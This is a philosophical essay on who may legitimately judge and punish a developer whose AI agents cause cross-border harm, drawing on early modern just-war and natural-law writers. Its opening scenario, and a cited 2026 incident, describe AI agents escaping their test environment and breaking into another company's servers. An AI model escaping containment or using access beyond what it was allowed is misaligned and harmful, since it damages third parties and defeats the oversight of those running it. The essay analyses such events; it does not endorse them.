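# Who May Judge and Punish Unsafe AI Deployments Where No Common Authority Exists

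## What it means to judge another's AI without a common superior

Developers, the companies and laboratories that train and run AI models, now build many of their systems as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps, writing code and using other computers as they go. An agent can do damage far from the machine it runs on. When that happens inside one country, courts and regulators decide whether the developer did wrong and what it owes, but across a border there is often no common superior, meaning a court or government with authority over both the accuser and the accused. Someone still has to decide whether there was a wrong and what may follow from it, and the parties most eager to decide usually stand to gain from the answer. This problem is several centuries older than AI.

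Suppose firm A, in state X, is testing how well its agents can hack. The agents get out of the test environment and break into the servers of firm B, in state Y. B sells online services, and A is one of its customers. X's government learns of the break-in and does nothing. B, the government of Y and a coalition of other worried states each consider whether to cut A off from services, freeze its assets, fine it, or disable the data centre in X where A runs its agents. The case is realistic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

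### Defence, prevention, reparation and punishment

B, Y and the coalition might all say they are holding A to account. That phrase covers four purposes, and an argument that supports one may not support the others.

Removing the agents while they are still inside B's network is defence, which means interfering with an attack that is under way or about to begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two ways to justify defensive harm. An attacker may be liable to the harm, meaning he has no right against it in the circumstances and no claim to compensation afterwards. Or the person harmed may keep all his rights, but the defender overrides them to avert a much greater evil; most people think the defender then owes him compensation. A may be liable, but a hospital that rents space in A's data centre is not. If Y shuts the building down to stop the agents,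 Y needs the second justification for harming the hospital and probably owes it compensation.

Philosophers disagree about whether A has to be at fault to be liable. On a culpability account, a firm that took every reasonable precaution is not liable. On Jeff McMahan's responsibility account, someone who knowingly runs a risk to others can be liable even if blameless, like a careful driver whose car goes out of control. A firm that tests hacking agents seems much like that driver. Critics of McMahan reply that bad luck is not enough to justify killing a person, which is a serious objection to killing but a much weaker one to blocking an account. Neither view depends on whether A deserves to suffer. Quong, another philosopher of self-defence, holds that desert plays no role in defensive harm, and therefore separates proportionality in defence from proportionality in punishment. B may do whatever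 is necessary and proportionate to remove the agents, but may not add further harm out of anger.

Once the agents have gone, there is nothing left to defend against. A may still run the same test next month, but acting now to stop that would be prevention rather than defence. Yaffe (2011), in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*, argues that in a significant class of cases the argument for harming someone to stop a wrong is much weaker when the wrong is not imminent, even if it is certain to come. In these cases, part of the justification is that the person would have deserved the harm had he gone through with the act. An act that has not occurred cannot make someone deserve harm, but an imminent act comes closer to doing so than a distant one. The case for targeting a data centre is therefore stronger when agents are attacking B from it now than when A plans to run a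 test there in the spring.

Alexander (2011) points out in *Self-Defense* that defence always comes before the act it is meant to stop, and that almost none of the large literature on it specifies how probable that act must be. This uncertainty is greater for prevention, since nobody can say with much confidence whether A's next model will escape too. An honest mistake may not protect the defender either. In an example from McMahan, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a homeowner aims her shotgun at a man she has every reason to think is an escaped murderer, but who is actually the murderer's innocent twin. On the responsibility account, she is now the one liable to defensive harm. Y would be in the same position if it disabled a data centre and the agents turned out to be running somewhere else.

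Meanwhile B has lost files and staff time. Reparation means making good that damage. Like punishment, it looks backwards, but it requires no condemnation. A loss alone does not give B a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* gives the example of a tennis match, where the loser may feel injured but the winner had no legal duty not to win. B therefore has to name a duty that A owed it and broke. Y may also have a complaint against X. Under the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, a state can commit a wrong by omission as well as by action. X's silence can be a wrong only if X had an obligation to act.

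Punishment is whatever A must bear because of its past wrong, beyond what defence or repair requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) defines legal punishment more strictly, as a burden that someone claiming authority imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, intending it both to be burdensome and to express censure. A parking ticket is only a penalty, because it deters without condemning. Punishment also requires a wrong that actually occurred, which Yaffe calls the Actuality Principle. The coalition therefore cannot punish A for what its next model would have done, however sure the coalition is.

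Authority is the harder requirement. Criminal law presupposes a state with the power to make it, and there is generally no such body above states. Philosophers who write about international tribunals disagree about what could take its place. David Luban thinks fair procedures can be enough if the crime is sufficiently heinous. Antony Duff also requires that the accused and those who call him to account belong to some community of shared norms. A break-in at a company is far less heinous than genocide, so Luban's argument gives the coalition little help. Duff's would depend on whether A and X share any norms about AI with the coalition. Both views also have the problem that punishing a firm can burden members who had no part in the wrong, including an engineer who argued against the test.

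The measure does not settle the purpose. Each of the measures on the table could serve several:

| Measure | As defence | As prevention | As reparation | As punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off services | B blocks A's traffic during the attack | B keeps A's account closed until A fixes its test environment | B suspends the account until A pays for the damage | B bars A for five years whatever A fixes or pays |
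| Freezing assets | Of little use against agents already running | Y starves the next test of money | Y holds the money against B's claim | Y keeps the money after A has met the claim |
| A fine | None | Only by deterring A or others | Only if the money goes to B and matches its loss, which makes it damages | The ordinary use |
| Disabling the data centre | Y stops an attack coming from it, if nothing milder will | Y acts before the next test | None, since wreckage repairs nothing | Y or the coalition destroys it because of the past attack |

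International law already uses this distinction. A state may answer a breach with a countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing another state's assets. In its commentary on the draft articles, the International Law Commission (2001) states that countermeasures are meant to induce compliance, not to punish, so they should end once the other state has stopped the breach and made reparation. The commission contrasts them with retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, such as ending voluntary aid, that needs no prior breach to justify it. The same test is useful for firms. If B keeps the account closed after A has paid what it owed and repaired its test environment, B needs some further reason.

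### The rule against judging one's own cause

All of this assumes that somebody has correctly decided what A did. The Roman emperor Justinian's code provides that no one shall be judge in his own cause, a rule lawyers still cite in Latin as *nemo iudex in sua causa*. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012) quotes two arguments for the rule from Thomas Hobbes. The first is that people presumably act for their own benefit, so they judge their own disputes badly. The second is about equality and applies even to a perfectly honest judge. If one side may sit as judge, so may the other. If Y is entitled to rule that A attacked B, X is equally entitled to rule that A did not, and the dispute remains unresolved.

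An interested judge is one who gains or loses by the verdict. A judge in a dispute over AI can have at least four kinds of interest, which favor different verdicts.

B is most clearly a judge in its own case when it is the victim, and this is the main thing the old rule forbids. B will tend to overestimate its losses and to see intent where there was carelessness.

A rival of A gains if A's data centre is shut down, even if A was innocent and the rival suffered no harm. Bonham's Case of 1610, the leading English precedent, involved a somewhat similar conflict of interest. A chartered college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised without a licence, and it seems to have received part of the fines. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the college's censors were "judges, ministers, and parties" all at once. An association of AI developers that judged a newcomer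 would be open to the same objection.

A business partner that sells A computing power, or owns part of A, has the opposite bias, because it loses money if A is shut down. Hobbes would have excluded such a judge too, because he considered a stake in one side's victory a bribe, even when the judge could not avoid having it. Courts have mostly dealt with financial interests in convicting the defendant. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the United States Supreme Court held that a trial violated the defendant's constitutional rights because the judge had a financial interest in finding him guilty.

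The judge may also be a fellow offender, such as a developer whose own agents have escaped or a state that ignored such an escape. It has reason to want a lenient verdict on the accused, because that verdict will be the precedent for its own case. In *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Lavoie* (1986), a judge had a similar interest, but it favored a ruling against the defendant. A state supreme court justice had helped to make a precedent that would affect a similar suit he had filed himself, and the U.S. Supreme Court found that his participation denied the defendant due process.

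One party can have several of these interests at once, as B does by being both A's victim and its supplier. A coalition may contain all four kinds, but we have no particular reason to expect the biases to cancel out. A coalition of A's competitors and a coalition of A's customers could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

Vermeule thinks the rule against judging one's own cause is a half-truth. American agencies routinely investigate, prosecute and decide cases under rules they wrote, and federal judges rule on judges' pay. He thinks it is never enough to object that someone is judging his own cause. One must also ask whether the conflict can be avoided and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more harm than good, for example through lost expertise. That loss is a real concern for AI, where many of the people who can reconstruct an agent's actions work for developers.

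### Where a common superior exists, and where it does not

If firm A moved to Y, the conflict would be easy to avoid, because both firms would answer to Y's courts, which handle punishment and civil claims separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* (2003) explains that in criminal law the state brings the case and punishes, while a civil dispute is typically between private parties. B could sue for its losses but would have no say over punishment, because a crime is a wrong for which the offender answers to the whole political community. B would keep a little self-help, meaning it could enforce its own claim without a court order by blocking A's traffic and, if the contract allowed, closing A's account.

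If A is again based in X but sells its models in Y, a common superior partly exists. Y can set rules for its own market, and states do punish foreigners for crimes on their territory. Y's regulator can fine A's local subsidiary or take its products off sale. But it cannot send inspectors into the data centre in X or compel A's engineers to testify, and A can always leave Y's market. The regulator's power over A is therefore roughly proportional to how much Y's customers are worth to A. The regulator also may not be impartial if Y has its own AI companies that want A to leave.

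No authority stands above X and Y unless both have agreed to a court. John Locke called this condition a state of nature. The draft articles on state responsibility did not change it, because the International Law Commission left compulsory settlement of disputes to the states themselves. Each state then judges for itself, much as in the constitutional system Vermeule describes, where each branch of government judges matters in which it has an interest and none can bind the others. He allows that the branches might check one another.

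The rule of necessity, which courts recognise, does not give Y authority to judge X. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) sums up the rule in words from an American case: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." Y could invoke it on the ground that every state able to judge a dispute about advanced AI arguably has some stake in it. But the rule helps only a judge who already has jurisdiction and whose only defect is interest, and Y has no jurisdiction over X. Even a neutral state with no AI industry would have none, because being unbiased does not give a state authority over another.

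X and Y could agree on a tribunal, which would solve both problems if it worked. Vermeule's discussion of electoral boundary commissions suggests how it might fail. The politicians who create an independent commission have a strong incentive to rig its powers and membership, and some try to undo its independence when they dislike the results.

### Five questions for a would-be judge

B may be well placed to say what happened on its own servers, and entitled to close A's account, without having any right to fine A. Whether B, Y or the coalition is a legitimate judge is therefore too broad a question. Five narrower questions apply to anyone who claims to judge another's AI.

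1. *What rule binds the accused?* A accepted B's terms of service when it became a customer, and Y's criminal law covers break-ins on Y's soil. A safety standard that the coalition's members wrote among themselves is another matter. It binds A only if A or X agreed to it, or if some more general duty stands behind it.

2. *Who finds the facts?* A has the logs of the test, and B has the traces on its servers. Neither half is enough to show why the agents did what they did, and an interested party holds each.

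3. *Who may respond?* The injured party has the strongest claim. The International Law Commission described countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured as controversial, and the practice in 2001 as embryonic, and it left the question open. Most members of the coalition would fall under that heading.

4. *With what measure?* The answer depends on which of the four purposes the measure serves. Even a proven wrong does not expose the wrongdoer to every measure regardless of severity, and in countermeasures the commission prefers what a state can later reverse. B can reopen an account and Y can release frozen money. Rebuilding a data centre takes rather longer.

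5. *Who reviews the response?* A state that takes countermeasures on its own reading of the facts "acts at its peril", in the commission's words: if there was no breach, the state has committed a wrong itself. That warning has force only if somebody other than Y can later find that Y was mistaken. X will say so immediately, of course, but X is as interested as Y.

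## 1539 to 1625: the wronged party as judge

European kings in the sixteenth century were in much the same position as X and Y. Lawyers trained in Roman law had long taught that the Holy Roman Emperor stood above them all, but the kings of France, England and Spain had rejected this well before 1500. In his introduction to Victoria (1964), *De Indis et de Ivre Belli Relectiones*, Ernest Nys gives an estimate of about 2,000 more or less independent kingdoms, republics and principalities in Christian Europe. He also writes that in the Middle Ages a free man who had been wronged could, broadly speaking, attack the offender and bring his whole family into the quarrel. Theologians and lawyers tried to end these private wars by reserving the right to make war to princes and the heads of political communities, which left open who would judge the princes.

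Francisco de Vitoria, spelled "Victoria" in that edition, was a Dominican friar who taught theology at Salamanca. He gave his answer in two lectures in 1539. The first, delivered in January according to *Defending Empire*, was about Spain's claim to the Americas, and the second, in June, was about the law of war. Both survive only because a pupil took notes, which were printed in 1557, after Vitoria's death.

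### Why the injured prince may judge

Vitoria, in *The Second Relectio*, allows only one just cause for starting a war, a wrong received. He argues that the prince who received it may also pass sentence. In his view, a society cannot hold together unless somebody has the power to deter wrongdoers, and natural law gives every society the powers it needs to survive, so a state may punish dangerous citizens. Human society as a whole also needs protection from the wicked, so it must have a similar power over them. But it has no government of its own and can act only through princes. Once a prince has justly gone to war, his enemies therefore come under his jurisdiction "as if he were their proper judge."

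Vitoria works out what such a judge may award by asking what a competent judge over both sides would do. That judge would order the aggressor to return what he took, pay for the damage and cover the cost of the war, so the injured prince may take all of this himself. He may also demand hostages, ships and arms if he needs them to keep the enemy from attacking again. Vitoria also accepts punishment in the strict sense, since he lets the prince punish the enemy for the original wrong even after recovering his losses and making his state safe. His main reason is deterrence, though he adds that a state does not remove its disgrace merely by winning.

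Even if the argument works, it proves only that somebody must be able to punish princes, not that the victim should do it. A neutral prince could also act for human society, and he would have less reason to exaggerate the offence. Vitoria even had a neutral judge available in the pope. In *The First Relectio*, on the Indians, he holds that when Christian princes are rushing into war, the pope can hear their claims and give a judgment they must respect. Popes seldom did so, which Vitoria attributes to fear that the princes would suspect them of ambition or would revolt against Rome. Christian Europe therefore had a common superior for some disputes in theory, but not one that anybody could rely on.

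Vitoria also let the injured party act when a superior existed but did nothing. If one city attacks another in the same kingdom, and the king neglects to punish the attacker or lacks the courage to, the injured city may go to war itself. On this view, a party may judge its own case when it has failed to get justice, whatever the reason. This is more realistic than a rule about formal authority but easier to abuse, because a party that dislikes a slow or cautious court can say that the court has failed.

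Vitoria allows a private person to use force only to defend himself and his goods at the moment of danger. He may not avenge the wrong later, or even take back stolen property once time has passed. Vitoria makes an exception when a foreign ruler protects the thieves. Suppose French brigands raid Spain, and the French king could make them return the loot but refuses. The king of Spain may then authorise the victims to take what they are owed from French merchants or farmers, even innocent ones. Because the French king broke his duty by leaving the raiders alone, the injured sovereign can collect from any part of the French state. Governments issued licences for this, known as letters of marque and reprisal. Vitoria thought them lawful but warned that they "open the way to plunder."

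### The duties of a prince who judges

Vitoria argues that a prince's sincere belief in his cause does not make a war just. Princes nearly always think they are in the right, so if belief settled the matter, most wars would be just on both sides and nobody could lawfully kill anyone in them. A prince must therefore examine his cause with great care and listen to those who oppose the war on grounds of fairness. He must consult good and wise people who speak freely and without anger, bitterness or greed. Neither his own judgment nor the opinion of a few advisers is enough.

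Councillors who could have stopped an unjust war but neglected to examine it share the blame. A subject who is convinced that the war is unjust must refuse to fight, even if the king commands it. Ordinary people who are not convinced may trust their rulers, unless the evidence of injustice is so plain that they could miss it only by choosing not to look.

Vitoria holds that a prince who still has doubts after examining the case may not attack. For example, if the king of France holds Burgundy lawfully and it is unclear who has the better title, the emperor may not take the province by force, because no court would evict a possessor on a doubtful claim. A prince who judges his own cause may not award himself more than a real judge would. If nobody possesses the land and one claimant offers to divide it, the other must accept, even if he is strong enough to take everything. A possessor must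 also investigate his own title and hear the other side calmly.

Vitoria says a victorious prince should also act as a judge between the two states, not as an accuser, when he sets the punishment, and should give the injured state satisfaction with as little harm to the offender as possible. If the French have burned one Spanish district, Spain may not seize the whole of France. If the enemy prince went to war in good faith, after careful inquiry and on the advice of learned and upright men, the victor may recover his losses and expenses but may not punish. Vitoria says this happens often, so the right to punish is much narrower than it first appears.

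These are sensible rules, and a prince who followed them would avoid many of the worst mistakes of a judge in his own case. But the prince chooses the advisers, and he decides whether any doubt remains and whether his enemy acted in good faith. He also risks little by being wrong, because Vitoria holds that someone who honestly fought for an unjust cause must return whatever he took and still has, but owes nothing for what he has consumed. The International Law Commission's modern rule, that a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk, is much harsher on honest mistakes. The most serious check in Vitoria's scheme is that councillors and soldiers may refuse to take part, but they are under the prince's power.

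### Spain and the peoples of the Americas

Spain's conquests were a hard test for any theory of this kind, since Spain stood to gain a continent if they were judged to be just. One popular justification was that the peoples of the Americas committed sins against nature, such as cannibalism and incest. Pope Innocent IV had argued in the thirteenth century that a pope could punish non-Christians who broke natural law, because God had punished Sodom. Others concluded that Christian princes could punish them with the pope's permission.

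In his lecture on the Indians, Vitoria denied that the pope could authorise the king of Spain to punish them for sins against natural law. The pope had no jurisdiction over people who had never accepted the faith, so he had none to give the king. Vitoria added that not every act against natural law could be clearly shown to everyone to be wrong. Nor could the pope take land from Christians for fornication or theft, even though they knew better than the Indians that they were sinning. If he could, Vitoria remarked, kingdoms would change hands every day, since every realm has plenty of sinners. He also argued that his opponents contradicted themselves, because they admitted that the Indians could refuse to recognise the pope's authority without giving cause for war, yet held that they had to submit to his sentence.

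So wickedness alone did not put a people under Spain's jurisdiction. But Vitoria held that anyone may rescue an innocent person from an unjust death. The Spaniards could therefore stop human sacrifice by force without asking the pope, even if the victims consented, and could replace the rulers if nothing else worked. Here he even calls Innocent's view sound, although he had argued against it at length. The two passages are easiest to reconcile if the Spaniards are defending the victims rather than punishing a sin. But Vitoria does not fully separate those purposes, and a conqueror could easily have moved from one to the other.

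Vitoria's list of wrongs that the Indians could do to Spain gave Spain wider grounds for war. He thought that the law of nations gave Spaniards a right to travel, trade and preach in the Americas. If the Indians refused to allow this and stayed hostile after every reassurance, Spain had been wronged and could make war. Its king would then be the lawful judge of his enemies, with power to take their goods and remove their lords. Spain would thus interpret the right, decide whether the Indians had violated it, and keep what it took from them.

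Vitoria saw some of this danger. He pointed out that the Indians had good reason to fear armed strangers, and if they attacked out of fear, the Spaniards were entitled only to defend themselves. He warned against imaginary causes of war and said he had heard of "many scandals and cruel crimes" by Spaniards. He also took care to explain that the royal treasury need not suffer if the conquest had no just title, since the king could tax the gold and silver trade instead. Requiring an injury limits a self-appointed judge only if that judge cannot keep expanding what counts as an injury.

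### Suárez and the argument from necessity

Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit who died in 1617, addressed the problem of the interested judge more directly. Schwartz describes him as far more systematic on war than Vitoria or Thomas Aquinas, and less concerned with the events of his own day. In his disputation on war, Suárez argues, much as Vitoria did, that the world needs some power to punish wrongs between states. Because states have no superior, he reasons, that power must belong to the injured prince, and the offender becomes subject to him by committing the wrong. Suárez then raises the objection that the same person would be both accuser and judge in one case, which seems contrary to natural law.

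Suárez concedes that the prince is both wronged party and judge. He replies that mankind cannot do without this kind of punishment, and that nobody has found a better way, humanly speaking, to carry it out. He adds that the offender has himself to blame, because he could have avoided the war by offering satisfaction. Suárez does not extend this to private individuals. A private person follows his own judgment and easily goes too far in revenge, while a public authority has public advice to guide it and acts for the common good. If the authorities cannot or will not punish, the individual must bear his loss.

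Necessity may give the prince a right to punish or only an excuse for punishing, and the difference matters to the accused. If the prince has a right, the offender has no complaint and should not resist, but if he has only an excuse, he has still wronged the other side and may owe compensation, even though we may not blame him much. The courts' rule of necessity cannot settle which he has, because it applies only to a judge who already has jurisdiction, and Suárez needs necessity to create that jurisdiction.

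I would put the answer in terms of a distinction that Vitoria draws, except that he uses it for a different purpose. 

Vitoria held that a war can never truly be just on both sides. If both princes believe in their cause, one is in the right and the other is blameless only because he is honestly mistaken. A similar distinction applies when a prince judges his own case out of necessity. If he has really suffered a wrong, has asked for satisfaction and cannot find an impartial judge, he has a fairly good claim to a right. If he is mistaken about the wrong, he has at most an excuse, however badly he needed a judge. The mistaken prince feels as sure as the wronged one, and Suárez gives the other side no way to tell them apart.

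The argument from necessity is also weaker for punishment than for the other purposes, because an injured prince can often obtain repayment and security without punishing the offender. Vitoria and Suárez would answer that offenders grow bolder when they only have to return what they took. They may be right, but that is a claim about how rulers behave, and it justifies only as much punishment as deterrence requires. The argument from necessity also fails once an impartial judge is available, because a prince who refuses arbitration can no longer claim that he must judge the case himself.

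### Grotius and the company as enforcer

Vitoria and Suárez both reserved punishment for public authorities. A Dutch trading company soon had reason to want a different rule. In February 1603 the captain Jacob van Heemskerck seized the *Santa Catarina*, a Portuguese merchant ship with a very valuable cargo, near Singapore. He was sailing for an Amsterdam firm that had by then merged into the new Dutch East India Company. The Dutch were at war with the king of Spain, who also ruled Portugal, but many people were uneasy about a private business taking ships on the other side of the world. An admiralty court in Amsterdam declared the ship a lawful prize in 1604, but the court belonged to the captors' own country.

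The company wanted a better defence and got one from Hugo Grotius, a lawyer in his early twenties. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hugo Grotius*, a friend with connections to the company asked him for a brief justifying the seizure. Grotius already believed, like his associates in the trade, that the company enriched the republic and weakened its enemies. He wrote a long manuscript on the law of war and prize, which first appeared in full in 1868.

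Its most original claim is that private people had a right to punish before there were states. Grotius reasons that a state gets its powers from the people who formed it, and nobody can hand over a power he does not have. Since states have the power to punish, individuals must have had it first. He also argues that a state punishes foreigners who wrong it, although they never consented to its laws. Its power over them must therefore come from natural law, which applied before any state existed.

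Grotius argued that people gave up most of this right in return for justice when they set up courts, and that they regain it where no court can help them. On the open sea near Singapore, the Dutch and the Portuguese had no judge they would both submit to. The company could therefore act as victim, judge and enforcer, and keep the cargo. Grotius also argued that the capture was lawful as part of the Dutch Republic's public war, so that his client would win even if readers rejected the argument about private punishment.

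The argument about foreigners is the better of the two. If a state may punish a foreign pirate who never agreed to its laws, the legitimacy of the punishment cannot depend on the pirate's consent. The argument about transferring powers is more doubtful, because a group can have powers that no member had alone. A university, for example, can award degrees, although none of its founders could have done so individually. Vitoria would say that a society has the power to punish because it needs that power. If so, there is no reason to suppose that individuals ever had it.

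Grotius was writing as an advocate for the company, which hoped to profit from his argument. That does not make the argument wrong, but it should make readers suspicious of the steps that help the company most, namely the revival of a private right at sea and the assumption that the company could judge the Portuguese fairly. In 1609 Grotius published part of the manuscript anonymously as *The Free Sea*, which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, again served Dutch commercial interests, this time during truce negotiations with Spain.

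### Grotius in 1625

Grotius was an exile in Paris when he published *The Rights of War and Peace* in 1625, and he insisted that he had written it like a mathematician, without any current dispute in mind. He was more cautious about private enforcement than before, and thought it better for a disinterested person to examine a quarrel than for the parties to pursue what each took to be his due. Still, he held that the private right to use force "still subsists" when the way to legal justice is not open. This can happen because nobody has jurisdiction, as at sea, or because a judge openly refuses to hear the case. Course notes from Pomona College point out a risk in the second condition, which is that a litigant who dislikes a ruling might claim that the judge had refused him justice. Grotius almost certainly did not mean to allow this, but he did little to rule it out.

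Grotius's most far-reaching claim is that kings may punish grave violations of the law of nature or of nations even when neither they nor their subjects were the victims (book II, chapter 20). He argues that individuals once had the right to punish for the good of human society, and that most lost it by becoming subjects. Sovereigns kept it because they have no superior, so a king's right to punish foreigners does not depend on ruling them. His examples of people a king may punish include pirates and cannibals.

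Grotius knew he was breaking with earlier writers. He named Vitoria, Vázquez, Azor and Molina as holding that a prince may make war only if he has suffered an injury or has jurisdiction over the people he attacks. They thought the power to punish came from civil authority, whereas Grotius thought it came from nature. He sided with Innocent IV, whose position Vitoria had worked hard to refute. Pufendorf and Vattel later rejected Grotius's view.

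The change partly addresses the problem of the interested judge. Grotius considers it more honourable to avenge other people's injuries than one's own, because a victim's pain may cloud his judgment or lead him to go too far. A ruler whom the offence did not harm lacks that bias, but he may have others, such as wanting the offender's land. Grotius warns that wars of punishment are suspect unless the crimes are very serious and very clear, or the punisher has some further ground for war. He also warns against mistaking the customs of one's own country for the law of nature. His own list of punishable offences shows how hard that mistake is to avoid, since it includes denying that God exists or cares about human affairs, which he thought rulers could punish by war if necessary.

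Grotius adds a condition that Vitoria and Suárez had not emphasised. He argues that nature does not determine exactly who should punish, but that it is most fitting for a superior to do it. Where no one holds higher office, an innocent person can count as the offender's superior, because the offender has lowered himself by his crime. An equally guilty person is not his superior and so should not punish him. Grotius connects this with Jesus's saying that the person without sin should cast the first stone. The condition still allows an innocent victim or rival to judge, and it gives each side a strong reason to investigate the other's past.

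When a cause is doubtful, Grotius recommends that the parties avoid war by holding a conference, going to arbitration or drawing lots (book II, chapter 23). He thought Christian rulers had a special duty to try arbitration, and he wanted them to hold congresses at which powers with no interest in a dispute could settle it and even compel the parties to accept fair terms. A lottery is at least unbiased, even if it sounds like a frivolous way to settle a quarrel between kingdoms. None of these methods works unless the parties agree to use it or others force them to, and a ruler who is certain of his cause will not think they apply to him.

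### What this would allow B and Y

Vitoria would let firm B expel A's agents while they were on its servers, but not punish A afterwards. State Y could examine the evidence, hear A and X, and authorise B to recover its losses from property in X if X could make A pay but refused to. Y could punish X only if X had acted in bad faith. Suárez would allow Y much the same if Y had first asked for satisfaction, and would tell B to bear its loss if Y did nothing. Grotius's argument about the *Santa Catarina* would let B punish A itself, but only if B could find no court to hear its claim, which is unlikely while both X and Y have working courts. By 1625, Grotius would also let a government that A had never harmed punish A for a grave and obvious breach of natural law. A careless test probably would not qualify, but a deliberate campaign of break-ins, which is closer to piracy, might. A government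 that had let its own developers do the same could not punish A. If X honestly gave a different but plausible account of what A's agents did, Y should offer a conference or arbitration before it seized anything.

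## 1651 to 1690: whether equals can punish each other

Grotius argued that no superior is needed to punish an offender, because the offender has lowered himself beneath any innocent person. This helps little in a dispute where each side thinks the other is the offender. Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf assumed instead that the parties stay equal whatever they have done, and concluded that equals may fight each other but cannot punish each other. John Locke also started from equality but concluded that everyone may punish everyone else.

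### Hobbes on arbitrators and enemies

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes sets out laws of nature, which are rules that reason recommends to people who want to stay alive. Several of them are about settling disputes. He distinguishes the question of fact, whether someone did the act, from the question of right, whether the act was against the law. Hobbes argues that the two sides are no closer to peace unless both agree to accept a third person's decision on these questions, so his sixteenth law requires them to go to an arbitrator.

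The next two laws disqualify the parties themselves and anyone with a stake in the result, for the reasons that Vermeule quotes. Hobbes defines a stake very broadly. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the chapter that contains these rules, he excludes anyone who would get more "profit, or honour, or pleasure" from one side's victory. This rules out both a competitor who wants A's customers and an official who would enjoy seeing A humbled. Hobbes adds that a biased judge does harm beyond the case by discouraging other people from using judges at all. When it is one party's word against the other's, the judge has to rely on one or more third-party witnesses, so if A's logs and B's traces conflict, the judge needs evidence that neither firm controls.

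Hobbes's rules always oblige people to want peace, but oblige them to act on the rules only when they have enough security that others will do the same. Someone who kept the rules when others did not would become their prey. A promise to arbitrate has the same weakness, since Hobbes thinks that without a common power over both sides, a promise based on mutual trust becomes void on any reasonable suspicion. The suspicion must come from something that happens after the promise is made. If Y agrees to arbitrate with X, it cannot later withdraw because of doubts it already had when it signed, but it could withdraw if X started moving A's money out of reach.

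In *Of Punishments and Rewards*, a later chapter of the same book, Hobbes defines punishment as an evil that a public authority inflicts on someone it has judged to have broken the law, in order to make people more willing to obey. This definition excludes private revenge, harm without a prior public condemnation, harm for an act that no law yet forbade, and harm from judges whom the sovereign never authorised. It also excludes the excess when the authority inflicts a greater penalty than the law sets. Hobbes calls all of these except private revenge acts of hostility.

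A five-year ban on A by the coalition would fail most of these tests. The coalition has no public authority over A, and it may have written its safety standard after the break-in. One can accept the tests without accepting Hobbes's politics. They cover several things that punishers normally claim to have but that self-appointed ones usually lack.

But A gains very little from winning the argument about the word. Hobbes holds that a state may inflict any harm on people who are not its subjects, including innocent people, if the harm benefits the state and breaks no earlier agreement. The victor in a war does not have to separate the guilty from the innocent. If Y's attack on the data centre is hostility, Y cannot call it justice, but Y also escapes the limits of justice, and the hospital renting space in the building has no complaint. The main limit that remains is Hobbes's seventh law, which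 forbids revenge that serves no future good. Pomona College's *Locke on Rights* (2024), a set of course notes, points out that Hobbes strongly separates convicted subjects, who get the penalty in the law, from enemies, who get whatever the sovereign decides.

This is a bad arrangement for outsiders. Hobbes is probably right that the coalition cannot become a court by using a court's vocabulary. But that does not mean everything short of a court is war without rules, and Pufendorf tried to explain why.

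### Pufendorf's limits on an injured equal

The German jurist Pufendorf built on both Grotius and Hobbes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pufendorf's Moral and Political Philosophy*. His 1660 textbook, *Two Books of the Elements of Universal Jurisprudence*, defines a law as a decree by which a superior binds someone subject to him. In Pufendorf's view, God is the superior behind natural law, so people can wrong each other even where there is no government. But he holds that human beings are free and equal by nature, and that nobody has authority over another adult until that person consents.

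Pufendorf's larger work, *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), applies this to punishment. He treats the power to punish as part of a ruler's authority over subjects. If neither of two parties is the other's superior, neither can punish the other, even when one has plainly broken natural law. Immanuel Kant later rejected punitive war between states for much the same reason.

An injured equal may defend himself, recover his losses and demand security against a repeat, and he may go to war for these things if the offender refuses them. The offender may suffer as much as if he had been punished, but the injured party must stop once the attack is over, the debt is paid and the future is reasonably safe. Y could freeze A's money until A paid B and repaired its test environment, but could not keep it frozen for another year to mark how serious the offence was. This is close to the International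 Law Commission's modern rule on countermeasures.

Pufendorf also rejected Grotius's claim that states got their power to punish from individuals, arguing that a group can have powers its members lack. If he is right, the fact that states punish is not evidence that individuals or equals ever had that power.

The weak point in this position is that a state can demand a great deal in the name of future security. Y might say that it will not feel safe until inspectors live in A's offices, or until A has no data centre left. A state that presents its fears cleverly can obtain nearly everything a punishing state could. Still, it has to justify its demands by the risk A poses, and A can respond by showing that it has changed. That response would not answer a claim that A deserves punishment, because A will still have carried out last year's test.

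### Locke's argument that everyone may punish

Locke knew Pufendorf's work and, as Haakonssen (2017), in *Pufendorf on Power and Liberty*, notes, much admired him. He disagreed with him about this, however. Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), admits that his own view "will seem a very strange doctrine to some men". His argument in sections 6 to 8 goes roughly as follows:

1. Before there is any government, reason forbids everyone to harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions.
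2. This law would be in vain if nobody had the power to enforce it.
3. By nature nobody has more authority than anybody else, so if one person may punish a breach, everyone may.
4. Everyone therefore has a right to punish breaches, as severely as is needed to prevent them.

Vitoria and Suárez had also argued from the need for enforcement, but did not show why the injured prince should be the one to punish. Locke fills this gap by arguing that people are naturally equal, so if anyone has the right to punish, everyone does.

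The second step is open to question. A law is not in vain merely because nobody punishes those who break it. People may follow it from conscience or to protect their reputation, and victims can already enforce much of it by defending themselves and seeking reparation. Locke's best reply is that these are not always enough, since no reparation can make up for a murder.

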